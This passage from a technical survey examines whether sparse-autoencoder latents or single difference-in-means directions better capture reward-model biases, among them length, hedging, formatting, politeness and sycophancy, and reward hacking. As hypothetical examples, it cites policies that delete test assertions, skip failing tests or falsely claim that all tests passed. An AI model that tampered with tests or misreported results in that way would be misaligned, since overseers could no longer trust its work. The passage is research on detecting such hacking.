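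In *absorption*, a general latent fails to activate where a more specific one is active. Chanin and colleagues studied a latent in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, that seemed to detect words starting with "s". It did not activate on "short", but a latent for that word did. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the initial "s", about a fifth of the general latent's. But its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Turning off the "short" latent made the model worse at naming the first letter, but had no significant effect when they first removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe.

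The pressure to use few latents causes absorption. The word "short" always starts with "s", so one latent that encodes both facts saves activating a second. In artificial data with four features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only in the presence of another. Absorption also appeared in every language-model SAE tested. A latent for "tampers with the tests" might therefore fail to activate when a policy deletes an assertion, if deleting assertions has its own latent. A projection on the general direction would still detect the tampering, because the specific latent's direction contains part of the general one.

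*Hedging* is nearly the reverse problem: an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features into one. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on activations containing two perpendicular features, one present 25% of the time and the other usually 20%. What the latent learned depended on how the features occurred together:

- When they were independent, the latent matched the more common feature alone.
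- When the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent took in some of the second as well. Its cosine with the second feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the first.
- When the second was merely more likely in the presence of the first, the latent mixed them if the penalty for activity was low, but not if it was high.
- When the second was less likely in the presence of the first, the latent took in a negative amount of it, and a higher penalty did not help.

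Training an SAE to reconstruct activations accurately can favour latents that mix correlated features. Suppose one feature occurs alone in 30% of activations and together with a second in 10%, and both have length 1. A latent that points exactly along the first feature misses the second whenever it occurs, so the average squared error is 0.1. Tilting the latent 17° towards the second adds a little error in the 30% but removes more in the 10%, and the average falls to 0.07. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B with between 128 and 65,536 latents, this hedging decreased with size but never disappeared. Larger SAEs also tend to have more absorption, so no choice of size avoids both problems.

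Latents also differ between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired up the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the weights that activate the latents and the directions they add. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of them. Two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Latents were more consistent between runs for an older SAE design and for smaller SAEs. Latents that appeared in only one of two runs were often easy to interpret, so a single run probably misses some meaningful features. Paulo and Belrose regard a set of latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not as the list of features that the model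 really uses.

Two latents may match only partly. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) compared latents by when they were active. In one pair, where both latents responded to "mom", "dad" and "my", 98.75% of one latent's activity could be matched to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of the other's activity. In SAEs on three language models, the weakest latents held only about 10% of total activity but accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch between runs. If hacking shows up partly in weakly active latents, those are the least reproducible part of a list of hacking-related latents.

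These problems arise even when every feature is linear. In SynthSAEBench, every feature is a direction by construction, yet the best SAE reached an F1 of only about 0.88, while linear probes averaged 0.974. F1 is 1 when a classifier catches every case and raises no false alarms. The probes had the advantage of labels, but a researcher with labelled hacked and good responses has that advantage too, and so has less reason to depend on an SAE.

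The difference in means is computed directly from the activations, so feature splitting, feature absorption and the choice of random seed don't affect it. But it does depend on which examples are used. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors for the same behaviour varied widely when computed from 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from repeated samples had cosine similarities above 0.99. However, a large sample makes the direction reproducible only within one prompt style, since different styles can give nearly perpendicular vectors.

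### A shared switch or a mere sum

Two different mechanisms could produce Δ. The network might compute one internal quantity, something like "take the shortcut here", that acts as a switch driving all 50 features. Alternatively, the 50 features might shift for 50 separate reasons, with nothing in common except that each shift tends to raise the reward, and Δ would just be the sum of those shifts.

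One forum author has conjectured that policies trained by reinforcement learning have a switch that starts a hack. On this view, the model could already carry out each step of one before training, and training only taught it some situations in which to start. Its predictions should then differ sharply from the original model's at a few tokens, such as where it starts to delete a test's assertions, and very little elsewhere. A linear probe could probably find the direction for this switch, and the author suspects there is exactly one. If training had instead changed the policy slightly at every token, a sum of many small contributions would be a more plausible description.

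A reward model has less need for a single feature that turns hacking on, because its head already sums the contributions of many features. If labellers slightly prefer confident, long and neatly formatted answers, training can give each of those features a small weight. Together, these weights could produce a large bias towards hacked responses, even if the network has no representation of hacking.

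The mechanism matters most when someone intervenes. If 50 perpendicular features each rise by 0.2 on average, nulling Δ removes that average difference completely. But the same average could come from each feature rising by 5 in one hacked response out of 25 and not changing in the rest. In a response where only one feature rose by 5, that feature would still be up by 4.9 after nulling, because each feature's vector is almost at right angles to Δ. If there is a switch, however, removing it at a layer before it affects the features should lower them all together.

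A switch that varies in strength would make the features rise and fall together among hacked responses but not among good ones, whereas length would make them do so in both groups. Another test is to leave one kind of hack out when building the direction. If there is a switch, the direction should still detect the missing kind, but a sum of separate features may fail because the new hack involves other features. *From Rebound to Remedy* applied a demanding version of this test to its coding policies by building a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs that did not involve code.

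### A direction always exists

The derivation does not show that the network represents hacking as a direction. Any weighted sum of vectors is a vector, and the mean activations of hacked and good responses will differ even if the network represents nothing about hacking.

Such a direction can also separate the responses used to build it far better than it separates new ones. Suppose someone randomly labels 100 responses "hacked" and another 100 "good", and the responses' activations have 4,000 independent coordinates. By chance alone, the two groups will be about nine standard deviations apart along their difference in means, giving an AUC of almost exactly 1. On new responses, the AUC will be about 0.5. The effect is weaker in real activations because their coordinates are correlated, but a direction should still be judged only on responses that weren't used to build it.

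Choosing the best of many layers adds another bias. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured it while looking for a direction that separates true from false statements in the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. With 45 pairs of statements, the best layer gave an AUC of 0.938 on held-out pairs. Vicidomini then repeated the whole procedure 200 times, including the choice of layer, with labels randomly swapped within pairs. These runs gave an average AUC of 0.588, and 5% of them exceeded 0.664. The truth direction is well above that threshold, but a hacking direction with an AUC of 0.65 from a similar number of pairs would fall below it.

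### Opposite shifts and style

Averaging works badly when the same feature moves in opposite directions in different settings. Suppose assertiveness rises by one standard deviation when a model hacks a coding task and falls by one when it hacks an essay. In either setting, assertiveness alone gives an AUC of 0.76. If half the pairs are coding tasks and half are essays, the average shift is zero and Δ has no assertiveness component. If 70% are coding tasks, the average shift is +0.4, so higher assertiveness counts as evidence of hacking in both settings. On essays, it then has an AUC of 0.24, much worse than guessing.

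Vicidomini found a real case of this, in which a truth direction built from affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones, such as "The Sun is not a planet". It usually ranked true negated statements below false ones. The directions for the two kinds of statement had a cosine of −0.415. If they have equal length, averaging them gives a vector only 54% as long, but keeps the part they share. This combined direction had an AUC of 0.954 on negated statements. Opposite shifts therefore don't rule out a useful common direction, provided that the pairs used to build it include both settings.

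The direction found also depends on how the differences are combined. Vicidomini's main method finds the line along which the differences within pairs are largest, ignoring their sign. When the pairs mixed affirmative and negated statements, opposite shifts therefore reinforced each other, whereas a mean would have cancelled them. This line had a cosine of 0.959 with the direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, but only 0.157 with the combined truth direction. On a mixture of two sets of factual questions, a single direction had an AUC of 0.638, compared with 0.841 for a probe that could use every coordinate.

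The other danger is that Δ can mix hacking with style, just as the direction in the Sydney and Canberra example mixed truth with tone. Suppose the 50 perpendicular features again shift by 0.2 each, and a feature for bullet points shifts by a full standard deviation because the hacked examples happen to use more of them. The 50 features contribute 50 × 0.04 = 2 to the squared length of Δ and the bullet points contribute 1, so a third of the squared length comes from formatting. With independent noise, the direction has an AUC of 0.89 on responses with the same formatting difference. The AUC falls to 0.79 if hacked and good responses use bullet points equally, and to 0.66 if the good ones use them more by the same margin.

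A confound can also make a behaviour look more one-dimensional than it is. Vicidomini read activations at the last token of each statement. When every statement ended in a full stop, the last token was always the same, and a full probe beat the single direction by 0.094 in AUC on average across several models. Without the full stop, the last token was the word that made the statement true or false, and the advantage shrank to 0.016 because the single direction was partly recording which word came last. The confound was visible in an AUC of 0.534 at the embedding layer, where the network has not yet processed the sentence. Researchers building a hacking direction can run the same check and match hacking and non-hacking examples for length, formatting and final token.

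### What a direction hides

A direction weights each feature by how much the feature shifts, which may have little to do with how harmful it is. Of 50 features that shift, two might be "skips a failing test" and "claims that all tests passed", while others are harmless, such as "explains the code at length". The projection onto the direction is a single number, so it can't show which features produced it. If a developer nulls the direction in a reward model, useful explanations may lose reward along with the false claims. A list of latents would at least show that explanations were involved.

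Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that finding the direction first and then passing it through an SAE gives misleading answers about what it contains. They built a difference-in-means vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. The SAE's decomposition of this vector was almost the same as its decomposition of a vector of zeros, and the same latent was most active in both cases, at 95 and 89. A difference in means is much shorter than a normal activation and lacks the parts that all activations share, so the SAE's constant bias terms dominated the result. Scaling the vector up did not fix this, because the shared parts were still missing.

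SAEs also can't represent a decrease, since latents are never negative. Of the latents active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour, so they contribute negatively to the direction. The SAE gives these a value of zero, and it may even represent a decrease in one latent as an increase in another that points the opposite way. A hacking direction might similarly consist largely of things that hacked responses lack, such as caveats and admissions of failure, and this kind of analysis would miss them.

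Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on the original activations instead, and subtracting the latents' values for one group from their values for the other. This allows negative changes and keeps the SAE's inputs similar to those it was trained on. In a reward model, one could then multiply each latent's average change by the effect of its direction on the score, and rank the latents by their share of the reward gap. They had not yet tested the approach, and note that using the SAE twice for each pair increases the potential error. The ranking would also depend on the SAE, so SAEs from two training runs could give noticeably different accounts of the same direction.

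## What sparse features found in reward models show

Several studies have found latents in reward models that change the score in predictable ways. Using them to reduce bias has worked best for biases tied to particular words or symbols, though part of the bias usually remains even in these cases. If a few latents accounted for all of a bias, a developer could name them, check them against examples and switch them off, and would have little need for a direction.

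### Phrases that raise the reward

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) was an early attempt to find sparse features in a preference model, another name for a reward model. The model had about 7 billion parameters, and Riggs and Brinkmann trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on six of its layers. They then selected the 2,000 training pairs, out of about 155,000, in which the chosen and rejected responses differed most in score, and looked for the latents responsible for the difference.

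The researchers shortlisted 300 latents using *attribution patching*, which estimates from gradients how much removing each latent would change the score. They then removed the shortlisted latents one at a time to measure the real effect. This took about a hundredth of the computation needed to test every latent.

Some of these latents were easy to name. One was active on "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Others responded to repeated text, web addresses, "Thank you. No problem!" and admissions such as "I stand corrected". Riggs and Brinkmann wrote responses to exploit them. On a question about the capital of France, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the right answer raised its score. Telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake raised the score a lot on this and several other questions.

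Removing the latents usually closed only part of the gap. Removing one latent for repeated text was not enough, and a search found a second, active on punctuation after repeated text, with a cosine similarity of 0.14 to the first. Removing both made most of the scores in one example about equal, but a gap remained across a larger set of prompts. Removing the five most influential latents for parts of web addresses did not eliminate the penalty for including a web address. Each bias therefore seemed to involve a small group of latents plus something the search had missed.

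This reward model was crude. A commenter on the post counted 940 pairs in its training data where "https://" appeared only in the rejected response and 199 where it appeared only in the chosen one, so always rejecting the response with a web address would be right in 83% of those pairs. Another commenter asked whether just reading high-scoring responses would have revealed the same biases, which Riggs and Brinkmann had not tested.

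### Turning a score into a list of contributions

A linear reward head allows a more systematic account, because the score splits up by latent. If b is the SAE's constant vector, z and d are the latents' activities and directions, and ε is the error in the rebuilt activation, the score is

r = w · b + z₁(w · d₁) + … + z_M(w · d_M) + w · ε

ignoring any constant in the head itself.

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately and still leave part of the reward unexplained. If an activation has length 10 and the error has length 1, the SAE has captured 99% of the squared length. But if the reward head's weight vector has length 0.5 and the error points along it, the latents don't account for half a point of reward. *IR³* (2026) therefore adds a penalty to the SAE's training for errors along the head's direction, which pushes the latents towards representing whatever affects the score.

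Zhang and colleagues avoid the error term altogether by having the head read the latents directly:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

They train an SAE on general text, using activations from the middle layer of a language model at the last token of each sentence. They then discard the later layers, keep the SAE's latents fixed, and train the earlier layers and the head on preference pairs. The resulting reward model, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional one with 7.5 billion, so a reward model built on latents can evidently be as accurate as an ordinary one. Replacing the trained SAE with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

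Researchers tested whether they could control a reward model by multiplying the weight of the latent most associated with safe responses by a constant. The scores of good responses to safety prompts rose, while other scores barely changed. Because the score is a weighted sum, changing a latent's weight always changes the score wherever that latent is active. The test therefore shows that this latent is active mostly on good responses to safety prompts.

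However, the labels given to latents can be misleading. GPT-4o labeled one latent with a positive weight "ethical considerations", but the texts that activate it include a stock closing line that invites further questions. A developer who trusted the label could miss a reward for polite sign-offs. Each score can also depend on many latents, up to 144 out of about 49,000 in the smaller version of the model.

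### Suppressing ten format latents

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to remove a bias by switching off latents. They targeted reward models' preference for Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists. They generated 500 answers in Markdown, then removed the symbols to get plain versions with the same words. They scored each latent by dividing the average difference in its activity between the two versions by the variance of that difference, after rescaling both. This score favours latents that respond consistently. They set the ten highest-scoring latents in the first ten layers to zero and put the SAE's rebuilt activation back into the network.

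The table averages their results for six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. In the benchmark's Easy pairs, the better response has richer formatting. In Normal pairs both responses have the same formatting, and in Hard pairs the worse response has richer formatting.

| Intervention | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| Set ten format latents to zero | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 69.9 |
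| Subtract the average format difference | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 | 51.5 |

Suppressing the latents raised accuracy on Hard pairs and lowered it somewhat on Easy ones, where formatting now gave the right answer less of an advantage. Accuracy on Normal pairs fell by only about one point, so the edit did little damage to judgements of content. But the gap between Easy and Hard pairs, which measures how much the reward models rely on style, shrank only from 41.9 to 29.5 points, leaving about 70% of it in place.

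Some of that remainder may come from other aspects of style, and some from further format latents. When Sun and colleagues suppressed up to 50 latents in one reward model, accuracy on Easy and Hard pairs continued to converge. They report that format latents are concentrated in layers 1–3, but they searched only the first ten layers. Their SAEs were trained on the original language model and reconstructed the reward models' later layers poorly. Those layers may well contain format information that this search could not find.

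The list of latents was also somewhat unstable. With 100 pairs of answers instead of 500, only six of the ten latents stayed the same, and the improvement on Hard pairs in the Skywork reward model fell from 9.2 points to 1.4. Latents found in Skywork also affected the five other reward models, with mixed results. In the Tulu reward model, they raised accuracy on Hard pairs from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered it from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy pairs and from 73.8% to 63.4% on Normal pairs. The models seem to share these latents but use them differently.

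The same procedure worked for politeness in a small test. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong response in 200 pairs lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness latents raised it to 66.0%.

### An unfair test of the direction

Sun and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that debiasing requires an SAE, but their alternative was a weak test of a direction. They subtracted the same vector from every activation, whether or not the response contained formatting, so the gap between formatted and plain responses stayed the same. For example, if the format coordinate is 3 in a Markdown response and 1 in a plain one, subtracting the average difference of 2 gives 1 and −1, whereas nulling the direction would set both to 0.

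Subtracting a fixed vector in the last layer would lower every score equally and leave every ranking unchanged. The rankings changed only because Sun and colleagues subtracted it in earlier layers, which are followed by non-linear steps. They also repeated the subtraction from layer to layer. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so a shift made in one layer carries into the next, and repeated subtraction may have overshot badly. Skywork's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on Easy pairs and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on Hard ones, as one would expect if the edit had turned a preference for formatting into a preference for plain text. The result is good evidence against subtracting a fixed vector at full strength in many layers, but little evidence for or against nulling.

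### Safety latents for sorting data

Latents can also help to find the training examples that matter for a particular property. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs concerning safety, and then trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on their activations. They ranked the latents by

s = (a_chosen − a_rejected) / (a_chosen + a_rejected + C)

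where a is a latent's total activity over all responses of one kind, and C is a constant that keeps rarely active latents from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the highest-ranked latents for relevance to safety, and 32 of them received the top rating.

To test these latents, Shi and colleagues scored each preference pair by comparing its two responses on the activity of latents associated with chosen responses minus the activity of those associated with rejected ones. They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the 5% of pairs with the highest scores and retrained the reward model. In the smaller model, the safety score on a benchmark fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while the score for ordinary chat rose from 89.4 to 91.3. Swapping labels in the pairs with the largest reward gaps instead lowered safety to 77.7 and chat to 57.5. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores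 raised the benchmark's safety score to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. Removing more pairs brought no further benefit.

The 32 latents therefore identify safety-related pairs with little effect on chat. Shi and colleagues did not edit the latents inside a reward model, so their results don't test whether doing so would change the model's reward score. Their pair score is a sum over 32 latents, so it is closer to a direction than to a single feature. They compared it with random selection and with the reward gap, but not with a linear probe or a difference in means trained on the same pairs, so it is unclear whether the SAE was necessary.

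The label problem also appears here. GPT-4o described the top-ranked latent as responding to content that engages in or promotes harm, but its score of 0.59 means the latent was more active in the chosen, safer responses. It may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals that explain what is wrong with a request.

### Small differences across many latents

Finding latents for hacking itself requires examples of hacking. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) uses reasoning steps that people labeled as normal or hacked, and looks for latents in the reward model whose activations differ between the two groups. It then applies a correction from causal statistics to reduce those latents' influence on the score.

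In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) used reward as the label, which is easier to obtain. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions written by policies during reinforcement learning, ran them through Llama 3.1 8B, a text-generating model, and trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the activations. The latents that differed most between the two groups differed by only about 0.1 in average activity, and these small differences were spread over many latents.

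The *silhouette* score measures separation by comparing how close each example is to its own group and to the other one. It is 1 for perfectly separate groups and around 0 for groups that overlap. Across all latents, the score was 0.005. Keeping only the latents that separated the groups and mapping them into fewer dimensions raised it to 0.79, but this figure is almost meaningless because the latents were chosen for their ability to separate the groups. In an existing SAE that had never been trained on these solutions, no latent passed the same selection.

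Much of the difference between high-reward and low-reward solutions was also in whether they were complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier given only a solution's length, whether it had a boxed answer and whether its reasoning section was properly closed had an AUC of 0.70. A classifier that used the words of the text reached 0.83.

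This is weak evidence that a tendency can appear as many small shifts. The figure of 0.1 is in units of activity, not standard deviations, so it does not show how hard the shifts would be to detect. Nagilla and colleagues also trained their SAE for only 500 steps on batches of 16, which is very little for so many latents, and a poorly trained SAE may itself spread a feature across many latents. They also compared successful solutions with failed ones, rather than hacked solutions with honest ones.

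### Naming a coordinate and choosing a direction

Ordinary SAE training doesn't tie latents to particular attributes, so Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) add supervision in *BIASREDUCER*. They train a small autoencoder on the difference between the final activations of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, and reserve one coordinate for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

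One part of the training loss makes the length coordinate track the difference in word count between the two responses more closely than any other coordinate does. A second part requires the length coordinate to rise when a rewrite lengthens a response and fall when it shortens one. A third part reserves an extra coordinate for changes that all rewrites share, to keep traces of rewriting out of the length coordinate.

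Supervision raised the average correlation between a coordinate and its attribute to 0.55, from 0.26 in an unsupervised autoencoder where Liu and colleagues picked the best-matching coordinate after training. The correlation fell to 0.17 when they left out the first part of the supervision. When they left out the second part, the coordinate moved in the right direction for 75% of rewrites, down from 99%.

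They then use the coordinate to find a direction. For each attribute, they compute the covariance between the activation and the coordinate's activity,

C = Cov(h, z)

and reduce the head's dependence on it:

w′ = w − λ [(w · C) / (C · C)] C

With λ = 1, the new head is at right angles to C. λ is chosen separately for each attribute, and the reward model's accuracy on ordinary preference pairs may fall by no more than two percentage points.

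This covariance is closely related to the difference in means. If an attribute is simply present (z = 1) in a share p of the responses and absent (z = 0) in the rest, then

Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p) × (mean activation with the attribute − mean activation without it)

so the two point the same way. The covariance extends the idea to attributes that vary by degree.

Liu and colleagues compared this direction with the coordinate's decoder direction, which is the one the autoencoder assigns to it. The table shows the average improvement, in percentage points, for five reward models from editing one attribute per dataset.

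| Coordinate | Direction removed | RM-Bench, Hard pairs | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Decoder | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Unsupervised, best match | Covariance | +4.4 | +6.9 | +1.1 |
| Supervised | Covariance | +6.2 | +15.7 | +6.0 |

Supervision helped on average, but not for every reward model. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the unsupervised coordinate did better on two of the three benchmarks. The choice of direction mattered more, since an unsupervised coordinate with a covariance direction did much better than a supervised one with its decoder direction.

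The reason for this is probably correlation between coordinates. If the autoencoder's reconstruction is accurate, the covariance direction for coordinate a is approximately

C_a ≈ Cov(z₁, z_a)d₁ + Cov(z₂, z_a)d₂ + … + Cov(z_M, z_a)d_M

The covariance direction adds the coordinate's own direction, weighted by its variance, to the directions of all the coordinates that vary with it, weighted by their covariances. Suppose the length coordinate has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.2 with each of 50 others, and all the directions are perpendicular unit vectors. The covariance direction then has length √(1 + 50 × 0.04) = 1.73 and a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the length coordinate's own direction. Two-thirds of its squared length comes from the other coordinates. If a single coordinate had captured the attribute completely and varied independently of the rest, the two directions would have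 been the same and should have worked equally well.

This is the best evidence among these studies that reward-model biases extend beyond individual latents, but it has limits. The autoencoder has only 128 to 256 coordinates, half of them active at a time, whereas an ordinary SAE has thousands, of which few are active. The covariance direction may also include properties that a developer wants to keep, such as thoroughness if longer answers tend to be more thorough. The benchmarks would partly mask this problem because in both Arena-StyleConflict and the Hard pairs, the better response has the plainer style, so a reward model that had begun to penalize long or formatted answers would also score higher. The main protection against this is the two-point limit on lost accuracy.

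Policies trained with an edited reward model behaved better than those trained with the original. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with both versions of one reward model, combining up to four edits. A judge model rated 53% of responses as unnecessarily verbose before training, 74% after training with the original reward model and 58% after training with the edited one. Quality was rated 4.29 out of 10 with the original and 4.53 with the edited version. Sycophancy appeared in 8% of responses with the original and 4% with the edited version, a difference of only four responses on 100 test prompts.

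### Conflicting results on steering

Researchers have also compared SAEs with simpler methods for steering text-generating models, and their conclusions conflict. *AxBench* (2025) concluded that even simple baselines do better than SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) applied the same benchmark's ratings to Gemma 2 9B, using Stack Exchange data, and concluded that SAEs can do better than simple baselines.

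Neither conclusion transfers easily to reward models. For one of the benchmark's scores, a judge model rates from 0 to 2 how clearly a concept appears in a text, "without regard for grammar or logical coherence". Making a concept appear in text is a different task from stopping a reward model from giving credit for it while leaving its other judgements intact.

### Concentrated biases and the size of the dictionary

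The biases that look most concentrated involve particular strings of text, such as Markdown symbols, "I don't know" and "Thank you. No problem!". A few latents can detect these strings because they look much the same wherever they occur. The penalty for web addresses was harder to trace to a few latents because different latents responded to different parts of an address. Length, confidence and sycophancy depend on the whole response and seem to be more spread out, but the evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' averages over attributes, so this may not hold for each attribute.

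The number of latents involved is a poor measure of concentration, because it depends on the size of the SAE, often called its *dictionary*. One can count latents in a way that gives less weight to minor ones. If the latents' contributions to a reward gap are c₁, c₂ and so on, all positive, the effective number of latents is

N = (c₁ + c₂ + …)² / (c₁² + c₂² + …)

If four latents contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of a point, the squares of their contributions sum to 0.30, so N = 1 / 0.30 = 3.3. If a larger SAE splits each latent into two equal halves, N doubles to 6.7, even though the reward model and the one-point gap stay the same.

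Sun and colleagues' ten latents come from a pool of about 1.3 million, with 131,072 in each of ten layers. At least three of the format latents they describe respond to the double asterisks that mark bold text. With a smaller SAE, the same bias might have appeared in fewer latents, but those latents might also have responded to other things, so suppressing them would have done more harm.

A reward model's accuracy is little help in choosing how many latents or coordinates to use. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of latents from 8 to 32 times the number of coordinates in the activation, the score on RewardBench 2 stayed between 62.5 and 63.9. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with several edits at once, halving the number of coordinates raised the improvement on one benchmark from 8.3 to 9.4 points but lowered it on another from 6.9 to 4.7.

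A better test of whether a bias is concentrated in a few latents would suppress increasing numbers of latents in SAEs of several sizes, measure how much of the bias disappears, and compare that with the effect of nulling one direction in the same reward model. If suppressing the first few latents removed most of the bias at every SAE size, a list of latents would describe the bias well. Sun and colleagues' results for 5 to 50 latents are the closest to such a test, but they come from a single SAE size and lack the comparison with nulling.

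## Finding and removing single directions in reward models

The study of format latents did not include a comparison with nulling, which removes only as much of a direction as each activation contains. Fein and colleagues tried nulling on several biases in five reward models. It nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging and reduced most length biases, but its effect on answer-position biases was uneven. It also removed far more helpful agreement than harmful agreement.

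### Five reward models and their contrast pairs

Four of the five reward models are recent and score well on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B were trained with the same recipe but from different language models, and AllenAI-Llama-8B was made by the team that created RewardBench 2. The fifth, DeBERTa, is older and much weaker. Most of the test questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA and BigBench.

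For each bias, Fein and colleagues wrote responses that differ in one respect:

| Bias | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A right answer, rewritten at length | The same answer, concise |
| Hedging | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" | "The answer is …" |
| Position | An answer at one place in the list of options | An answer at another place |
| Agreement | The answer that the user suggested | A different answer |

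They recorded the last layer's activation at the last token, just before the reward head, and took the difference in means. They computed most of the directions from 500 to 1,200 questions per dataset, separate from the test questions.

To build the length pairs, the researchers had a language model try each GSM8K problem 100 times and kept one right and one wrong solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the right solution to about 477 words. The length direction compares the short and long right solutions, so correctness does not vary within each pair. The wrong solution is used for testing, since a reward model without a length bias should score the right solution above the wrong one equally often whether the right one is short or long.

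### What nulling does to a score

If p is the direction and h an activation, nulling gives

h_null = h − α(p · h)p

Here α sets the strength of the subtraction, and α = 1 removes the component along p entirely. To remove several directions, one first makes them orthogonal and then subtracts the component along each.

Suppose the reward head is w = (1, 0.5) and the direction p = (0, 1) encodes only length. A short correct answer at (3, 1) scores 3.5, and a long wrong answer at (2, 4) scores 4, so the reward model ranks the wrong answer higher. Nulling p sets the second coordinate to zero, which changes the scores to 3 and 2, so the correct answer now scores higher.

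Now suppose that the second coordinate also rises when an answer is correct. A right answer at (3, 4) scores 5 and a wrong answer at (3.5, 1) scores 4, so the reward model ranks them correctly. Nulling the same direction leaves (3, 0) and (3.5, 0), which score 3 and 3.5, so the wrong answer now scores higher. The calculation is the same as in the previous case, but here the removed coordinate carried information that the reward model needed.

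With a linear head, the effect on the score is easy to work out:

w · h_null = w · h − α(w · p)(p · h)

Nulling therefore has no effect if the head is perpendicular to p, however well p separates the two groups. (In the last layer, nulling is also equivalent to editing the head's weights.)

The formula also implies that if p is the difference in means and α = 1, the two groups have identical average activations after nulling, and so identical average scores. This holds for any contrast, even one between randomly labelled responses. Removing the average bias on the examples used to find p is therefore no evidence about how the network represents that bias. The experiments have to show that the correction carries over to new questions, that it works in individual comparisons and not only on average, and that the reward model can still recognise a good answer.

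### Length and hedging

The table shows how often each reward model preferred the right solution to the wrong one on GSM8K, before and after Fein and colleagues nulled the length direction.

| Reward model | Concise right answer (%) | Verbose right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
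| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards length. It scored 83.7% on verbose answers but no better than chance on concise ones, so it was mostly rewarding the extra words. Nulling removed this bias and left a reward model that could not judge these solutions at all.

The four newer models have the opposite bias and penalise verbosity, probably because their developers selected training data to discourage a preference for long answers. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, nulling cut the gap between concise and verbose answers from 25.0 points to 6.4 without lowering accuracy on concise ones. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

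Removing the same direction also changed scores on RewardBench 2, whose prompts are much more varied. DeBERTa's correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. AllenAI-Llama-8B's rose from 0.37 to 0.44, which Fein and colleagues interpret as undoing part of the penalty on long answers. But this model already gave longer responses higher scores on this benchmark, so we can't tell whether the rise corrects a bias or adds one without knowing how much higher those responses deserved to score.

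Nulling worked best for hedging. The accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged fell from 22.6 points to 0.5 in AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 27.1 to 0.8 in Skywork-Llama-8B. In DeBERTa it fell from 9.4 to −3.6, leaving a slight preference for hedged answers.

Nulling also revealed a link between accuracy and the preference for directness that the bias had hidden. Before nulling, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the right answer to the hedged version 99.7% of the time on MMLU questions that it ranked correctly, and 98.6% of the time on those it ranked wrongly. After nulling, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%, so the model now tended to favour directness on questions it ranked correctly and hedging on the others.

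Removing the direction also weakened a preference that Skywork-Llama-8B should have kept. On questions it could answer, it now preferred the direct right answer in only about two-thirds of cases. The direction evidently carried some of the wanted preference for directness along with the unwanted part.

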